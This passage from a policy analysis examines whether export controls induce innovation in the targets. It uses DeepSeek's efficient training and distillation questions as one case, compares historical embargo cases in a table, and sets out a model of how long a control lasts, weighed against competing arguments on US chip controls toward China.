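The experiments are small. V3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the larger test model, and neither test reached the scale at which the dependent methods are expected to help. The combined gain from the three independent methods fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, so their benefit may depend partly on scale. The upper estimate for the mixture of experts comes from comparing V3 with Llama, so it also includes the effect of DeepSeek's other methods.

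### Who gains when DeepSeek publishes

DeepSeek publishes its models and describes its methods in detail. Liang said in 2024 that the company loses nothing by doing this and earns respect, which helps attract talent. Publication also lets any American laboratory use the same methods on more chips.

A developer's capability is roughly its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose American developers have six times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and a Chinese company discovers a way to train three times as efficiently. If it keeps the method secret, the American advantage shrinks from sixfold to twofold. If it publishes the method and everyone adopts it, the advantage returns to sixfold, and both sides can build better models than before. If the method works better with more computing power, the side with more chips may gain more.

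Heim and Huang call these two results the access effect, which lets smaller developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect, which lets larger ones go beyond it. The access effect still weakens controls meant to keep a particular capability from the target, such as a model that can help with cyberattacks, but it weakens controls meant to preserve a lead much less.

CSIS reports that American companies were applying DeepSeek's methods within weeks of the R1 release. They had probably discovered some of these methods already, since leading American laboratories keep much of their work secret. Because of that secrecy, knowledge flows more freely from DeepSeek to its American rivals than from them to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek has also learned a lot from research published elsewhere. Barnett traced 17 innovations in V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five itself. He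 thinks even that number is inflated, because companies tend to cite their own work.

### Learning from rivals' models

DeepSeek may also have kept its costs low by training its models on the output of American ones. In this process, called distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT.

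That evidence also has an innocent explanation. By 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens would have included a good deal of it. The technical report describes distillation only from DeepSeek's own R1 series.

Distillation could explain part of V3's quality, but not why it needs so few operations per token, which follows from the model's design. Anybody can check the design because DeepSeek released the model, and American researchers have reproduced some of the results. If distillation did contribute much, DeepSeek's success would depend on American companies continuing to release better models for it to learn from, much as Soviet computer makers depended on IBM, and would be weak evidence that scarcity leads to invention. Companies outside China use distillation too. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) give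 Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example of models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### Chinese models in late 2026

DeepSeek has released new models steadily since V3. DeepSeek's website (2025) lists a preview of V4 in April 2026, and V4.1-Flash followed in September. V4.1-Flash is a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters, fewer than V3 had. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash beats Moonshot's Kimi K3, also Chinese, on several tests of programming and computer security, and beats two American models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of them. American companies have since released stronger models. An October update completes tasks faster and with shorter outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

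Chinese models are also much cheaper to use than American ones and competitive with them on capability, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). But a low price for users doesn't show what training cost, and reliable training costs for the newest models are scarce. It is also hard to determine which chips they were trained on. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, designs its own chips and also had American approval to buy Nvidia's H200. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report from June that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300, a much better chip than the H800, despite the controls. V3 therefore remains the best-documented case, and chip scarcity may have influenced the newer models less than it influenced V3.

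The most specific estimate of DeepSeek's position comes from minutes of Liang's meeting with investors. Zhang Yushuo reported the minutes in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, but neither Liang nor the company has confirmed that they are genuine. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and used about a twentieth of their computing power. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100-family chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The world's largest models used roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, while China's best used tens of billions.

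This lag is longer than Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months for Chinese models in general. Liang was raising money to buy computing power, so he had a reason to stress how much the shortage held DeepSeek back. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent.

The figures in the minutes, if genuine, are roughly what one would expect of a good laboratory that kept up with worldwide progress, and they can be explained without an extra gain in efficiency caused by scarcity. DeepSeek had a twentieth of the American companies' computing power and lagged them by little more than a year, but a year earlier those companies had much less computing power themselves. If theirs grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate that CSIS cites, DeepSeek was matching their models of 12 months before with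 about 4.3 times less computing power than they had at the time. If the lag was 18 months, it was using about half as much as they had. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, would reduce the computing power required by a factor of 3 in 12 months and 5.2 in 18.

DeepSeek's recent fundraising also suggests that efficient methods have not replaced chips. For almost three years the company relied on Liang's own wealth. The Information reports that this changed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed DeepSeek. It then raised about $7 billion, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, write that it wanted more money, partly to increase its computing capacity. By November it had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), according to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. In Acemoglu's terms, DeepSeek's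 methods look chip-complementary, because the company has used each efficiency gain to pursue a better model and now wants more chips than before.

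## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Soviet mills made basic large pipe within months of NATO's embargo, but didn't make pipe good enough for the northern gas fields until the mid-2000s. How long a control remains effective depends heavily on what the target needs the technology to do. In the table, a substitute counts as usable once the target was using it regularly, even if the import was better.

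| Case | Loss | Leakage | Response | Domestic cost | Years to a usable substitute | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton, 1806 | British yarn | Low in the north, high in the south | Adopted known machines | High at first, lower over decades | Up to 6 | Strong between regions, weak for France as a whole |
| British cotton, 1861 | American raw cotton | Indian cotton on open sale | New gins and cleaning machines | Waste of Indian cotton down by a fifth to a third | 1–3 | Strong |
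| Rare earths, 2010 | Part of China's supply | Quotas let some through | Patents for using less | Not measured | About 3 for some new supply | Fairly strong |
| Soviet pipe, 1962 | Large steel pipe | Italy, Sweden, perhaps Romania | Welded two narrow sheets | Below import prices, but worse pipe | Under 1 for basic pipe, over 40 for northern gas | Weak |
| Soviet computing, 1949–94 | Computers, chips, tools | Theft and illegal sales | Copied IBM and Intel | Unknown | About 5–7 after each original | Weak |
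| Indian supercomputer, 1987 | The larger Cray | A smaller Cray, all the parts | Parallel computer | Project cost about as much as a Cray or more | 3 | Moderate |
| Indian rocket engine, 1993 | Know-how | Seven Russian stages | Developed its own | Unknown | 20 | Moderate |
| US rule of 2007 | Goods for Chinese military use | Civilian sales | More patents, probably more research | Not measured | Unknown | Fairly strong for patents |
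| Entity List | US goods and technology | Licences, affiliates | Studies conflict | Not measured | Unknown | Moderate |
| Chinese chip factories, 2019 | EUV scanners, later other tools | Older ASML scanners, stockpiles | Repeated patterning, Chinese tools | Perhaps 4 times TSMC's per working chip | 18–25 for EUV (forecast) | Weak |
| Chinese AI chips, 2022 | Nvidia's best chips | Smuggling, rental, TSMC dies | Many weaker chips linked together | About 60% above Nvidia's price for the same speed | None for weaker chips; no equal yet | Weak |
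| DeepSeek, 2022 | Fast links between chips | Nearly full-strength H800s | Efficient training | 11 times fewer chip-hours than Llama | 2 | Weak |

Five of the twelve rows concern China and share a government and a home market, so they are not independent tests. The table also leans towards capable targets. Liu and colleagues note that countries such as North Korea and Iran publish too little data for this kind of study, and cite research finding that trade sanctions reduced North Korea's output and real income. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), a University of Maryland report, concludes that denial has slowed "determined proliferators" but rarely stopped them. Analysts usually call a state determined because it persisted, so that record leaves out countries that gave up.

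### Ways around the loss

Most of the quick responses in the table worked around the missing item. French spinners did reproduce foreign machines quickly, but those machines were cheap and already proven.

Saying that a technology can be designed around risks being circular, because people tend to say it once somebody has done it. An exporter could ask in advance whether a larger quantity of something worse would do the job. More processors can make up for slow ones, and a second weld can make up for narrow steel sheet, but no number of weak engines would have given ISRO's rocket the upper stage it was designed for.

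Workarounds also have limits. The Soviet pipe with two welds was unsuitable for the far north, and each new SMIC process will probably need more patterning than the last. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* concedes that Chinese workarounds may be less efficient and less profitable, but expects the resulting products to be nearly as good and to win enough customers to pay for further research. That is plausible for phones and cars, but less so for AI chips, because a factory that gets fewer working chips from each wafer has fewer to sell.

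This condition has the broadest support, since it holds for textiles, steel, computing and rockets in five countries.

### Products and the means of making them

India developed a substitute supercomputer in three years when it could buy all the parts but not the finished machine. It took 20 years to develop a substitute for rocket stages, which it could buy finished but without the know-how to make them. French entrepreneurs did little mechanised spinning while Britain withheld machines but sold yarn. They did a great deal once yarn became scarce, because they could still get machines and mechanics. All three cases suggest that an export control induces the most innovation when it blocks access to a product but not to the means of making it.

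American policy towards China has often done this. A witness at a House hearing in November 2025 complained that Washington had failed to deny China "the machines that make the machines", according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) judges that the restrictions on tools slowed Chinese chipmaking significantly, but that the restrictions on chips had not prevented Chinese developers from building competitive models.

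The effect of blocking a product rather than the means of making it is hard to separate from the difficulty of the technology. A hydrogen engine would have been harder to build than a parallel computer even with the same access to parts. The pattern is therefore suggestive. The French evidence helps separate the two because the technology was the same before and after yarn became scarce.

Controls on chipmaking machines are also easier to enforce than controls on chips. According to the CSIS paper, the machines come in small lots and are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain, whereas chips are small and made by the million. But a country imposing controls also needs other supplier countries to cooperate. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that unilateral American measures led to higher exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore.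 Goswami lists joint control by several supplier countries among the main requirements for successful denial.

### Technologies that kept advancing

ISRO could take 20 years to build a hydrogen engine because one finished in 2014 did the same job as one from 1994. Delay hurt Soviet chipmakers more, because each Western chip they copied was out of date by the time they could make it. Huawei's chips are several times better than they were in 2019, but Nvidia's have improved more.

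Progress abroad can also help a target. C-DAC's computers improved because Western companies kept making faster processors and India could buy them. DeepSeek likewise drew on methods that foreign laboratories had published. Progress abroad hurt the Soviet Union and Huawei because they were cut off from much of the equipment that made it possible.

Del Sozzo and colleagues write that there is little current or historical evidence that performance gaps created by controls last long. The cases in the table only partly support this. Targets usually got the specific thing they had been denied, but the Soviet Union was still several years behind in microelectronics in the mid-1980s, and the gap between Huawei and Nvidia has widened. Controls have evidently been better at preserving a lead in a fast-moving field than at permanently denying any one product, although central planning explains most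 of the Soviet lag.

### Skills, customers and state plans

There is good evidence within China that absorptive capacity affects how firms respond to export controls. After the 2007 rule, firms that already had patents responded several times as strongly as others, and the most experienced firms on the Entity List kept up their patenting. The evidence from comparing countries is weaker. The planned Soviet economy absorbed technology badly and China's economy absorbs it well, but these are only two countries, and they differ in many other ways. China's capacity is also uneven. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of the country's AI chips may be idle, partly because state-owned firms have managed their data centres badly.

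A large home market matters mainly in the Chinese case. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to the Senate, Allen points out that China's market is big enough to give its chip firms the economies of scale that South Korean and Taiwanese firms could reach only by exporting. A protected market also helped spinners in northern France. But the Soviet Union had a large captive market for compressors and never got enough reliable ones, so size does not help much if producers gain nothing from pleasing their customers. India's market for supercomputers was small, and PARAM succeeded anyway because foreign firms had already paid to develop its processors.

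The Soviet, Indian and Chinese governments all wanted self-sufficiency before the controls or soon after, but their industries had very different results, so state ambition can't explain the differences. British machine makers and foreign users of rare earths responded to prices without it. State money can still affect how sanctioned firms perform. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which sanctioned Russian firms did better after 2014 because of government subsidies.

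The cases cannot settle whether a control makes a state's existing plan work better. Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) argues that controls did so in China, where technology companies had avoided local chips for fear of falling behind abroad. On this account, the first national chip fund, worth about $20 billion, achieved little until the controls removed the choice of using foreign chips. But with controls in force, Chinese factories supplied about 30% of the chips China used in 2025, against a target of 70%, according to CSIS.

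Allen compares chips with industries on which the United States did not impose export controls, such as solar cells and electric cars. In cars, much of the learning came from Tesla's arrival in Shanghai. More than 95% of the parts for its factory there now come from within China, and suppliers that it helped to improve also serve its competitors. Allen says that solar panels and cars are easier to make than lithography machines. China's progress in these industries therefore shows that it can catch up without controls, but not how quickly it would have done so in chips.

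### How far induced innovation could shorten a control

The life of a control in the opening section's model is:

T = ln(kC/B) / (g + d)

As before, k is the control's penalty on the starting cost C, d is the rate the control adds to the normal yearly fall in cost g, and B is the most the target will pay.

No case measures d, so it has to be estimated from research activity. The estimates here assume, probably generously, that costs fall in proportion to the rise in patenting. With g at 0.25, the 41.3% rise in patents after the 2007 rule gives a d of 0.25 × 0.413, or 0.10. The 65.1% rise in patents related to the controlled goods gives the high value, 0.16. The low value, −0.025, comes from the World Bank study of the Entity List, in which patents fell by 9.9%.

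The low value of k is 1 because C-DAC could still buy all its parts. The high value is 3, based on the estimate that an AI chip costs two to three times as much to make in China as at the foreign factories Huawei lost access to. The values of g and C/B are assumptions. One target in the table starts far behind, with a cost 100 times what it will pay, and the other starts close, with a cost 4 times what it will pay.

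| Added rate d | Cost penalty k | Life in years, distant target | Life in years, close target | Crossover on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reaction) | 1 | 18.4 | 5.5 | None |
| −0.025 | 1 | 20.5 | 6.2 | Never |
| −0.025 | 3 | 25.4 | 11.0 | Never |
| 0.10 | 1 | 13.2 | 4.0 | At once |
| 0.10 | 3 | 16.3 | 7.1 | After 11.0 years |
| 0.16 | 1 | 11.2 | 3.4 | At once |
| 0.16 | 3 | 13.9 | 6.1 | After 6.9 years |

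The most favourable combination for the target shortens the control by 39%. If the control also triples the starting cost, the same response shortens it by about a quarter for the distant target. For the close target, the control would then last 6.1 years, longer than the 5.5 it would have lasted with no reaction. The crossover, when domestic cost falls below what it would have been without the control, would come only after both cost paths had reached the price the target will pay.

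These figures assume that the response continues at full strength for as long as the control lasts. The data on the 2007 rule cover about six years, so the table's figures for longer-lasting controls are extrapolations.

Losing foreign teaching could push d much lower. ISRO expected its engine to take six years with imported know-how and 15 without. If time is inversely proportional to the rate of progress, denial cut that rate by 60%, which would make d −0.15. The control on the distant target would then last 46 years even without a cost penalty. This estimate relies on one agency's forecast for one engine, and ISRO took longer than it forecast.

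A moving frontier has an even larger effect, because the yearly fall in the import's price is subtracted from the formula's denominator. At Nvidia's rate of about 0.35, even a distant target with a d of 0.16 and no penalty would need 77 years to catch up. Chinese chipmakers should do better, because some of the same worldwide progress lowers their costs too, so a g of 0.25 is probably too low for them.

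The formula also leaves out quantity, which may matter more than cost for AI chips. Many Chinese buyers would accept Huawei's higher price for computing power, but Huawei's total output in 2025 was about a twentieth of Nvidia's. The control can therefore keep limiting China's computing power after domestic chips become affordable.

### What each policy has to assume

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, warns policymakers about controls that lead to permanent alternatives to American products. He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations. He accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use weaker technology, but expects them to produce a stronger competitor in the end. His main evidence is that Nvidia dominated the Chinese market five years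 ago and Chinese firms now have a growing share. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) similarly finds Huawei more innovative than it used to be.

Castro can rely on such before-and-after comparisons only by assuming that Chinese chipmakers would have stayed weak if Nvidia had been free to sell its chips in China. The poor results of earlier subsidies support that assumption, though the history of solar cells does not.

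The case for few and narrow controls also depends on how much they cost American firms. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, another ITIF report, estimates that a complete break with China, which would go far beyond any current control, could cost US firms about $77 billion in chip-industry sales in the first year. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation.

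Wessner (2026) of CSIS argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and proposes combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. This argument assumes less, because it holds whether induced innovation is large or small, as long as the delay is temporary and the United States uses it well.

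Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) argues similarly about the H20, accepting controls on advanced chips for China's military but saying the effective ban on this weaker chip goes too far. Sales can preserve dependence only if Beijing lets companies buy, and CSIS reports that Beijing has been telling them to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Buyers also have to trust that supply will last. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Cold War exporters complained that Washington's "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts. The H20 was similarly legal, then blocked, then legal again within months.

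Even if both conditions held, the lost orders would have to slow Huawei by more than the imported chips helped Chinese AI, and they probably would not while SMIC's factories are full. The answer also depends on how soon AI far beyond human ability arrives, as the title of Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* indicates. If it is only a few years away, a delay of a few years could cover the period that matters most, and a stronger Huawei in the 2030s would be a small drawback. Huawei's growth matters more if such AI is decades away.

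Allen considers the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment the most important the United States has established. He believes that no American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace foreign tools, and that Washington should therefore make the effort as expensive and complicated as possible. In the formula's terms, he assumes that tighter controls raise k a good deal and d very little. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) also argues for stronger equipment controls.

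SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV scanner in April 2018, and Allen thinks that with such machines Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the leaders. The AI Frontiers article makes a stronger claim, predicting that SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Both assume that SMIC would have used the scanners well. Owning them is clearly not enough, since Intel has them and the article still predicts that SMIC would have overtaken it. SMIC's reportedly low yields at 7 nm, which TSMC first reached without EUV, are another reason to doubt the assumption.

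The argument for acting early is stronger. According to Allen, Chinese toolmakers had both the motive and the means between the export ban on ZTE in 2018 and the controls of October 2022. C-DAC succeeded with the same combination. But early controls require early agreement among allies, and the rise in equipment exports that Bonnet and colleagues found suggests how much controls can leak when one country starts alone.

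In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026), the law professors Bloomfield and Gordon argue that the controls falter because they are unstable. When Washington relaxes the rules, China stockpiles equipment and rents computing power. When it tightens them, American firms lose sales and have less reason to invest in research. They call the result "the worst of both worlds". Cold War controls were steadier, they argue, partly because the US government paid for 65% of the country's research and development in 1960 and was a leading customer for new technology. By 2024 its share of research and development funding was 19%, and companies such as Qualcomm earned a large part of their revenue in China. Bloomfield and Gordon would tighten the controls and give the affected industries tax credits to make up for lost sales.

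Their proposal assumes that American research depends on Chinese sales, but the CSIS study of 30 companies has not detected such a dependence so far. They concede that lost sales may not reduce output while factories are full, but they expect the losses to affect long-term plans, and a study of recent years could easily miss that effect.

The cases provide less evidence about how leaks affect Chinese chipmakers, which can lose customers to smuggled chips or gain capacity from stockpiled machines. A leaky control can build up China's chip industry only if the threat of being cut off creates more demand for domestic chips than the leaks take away.
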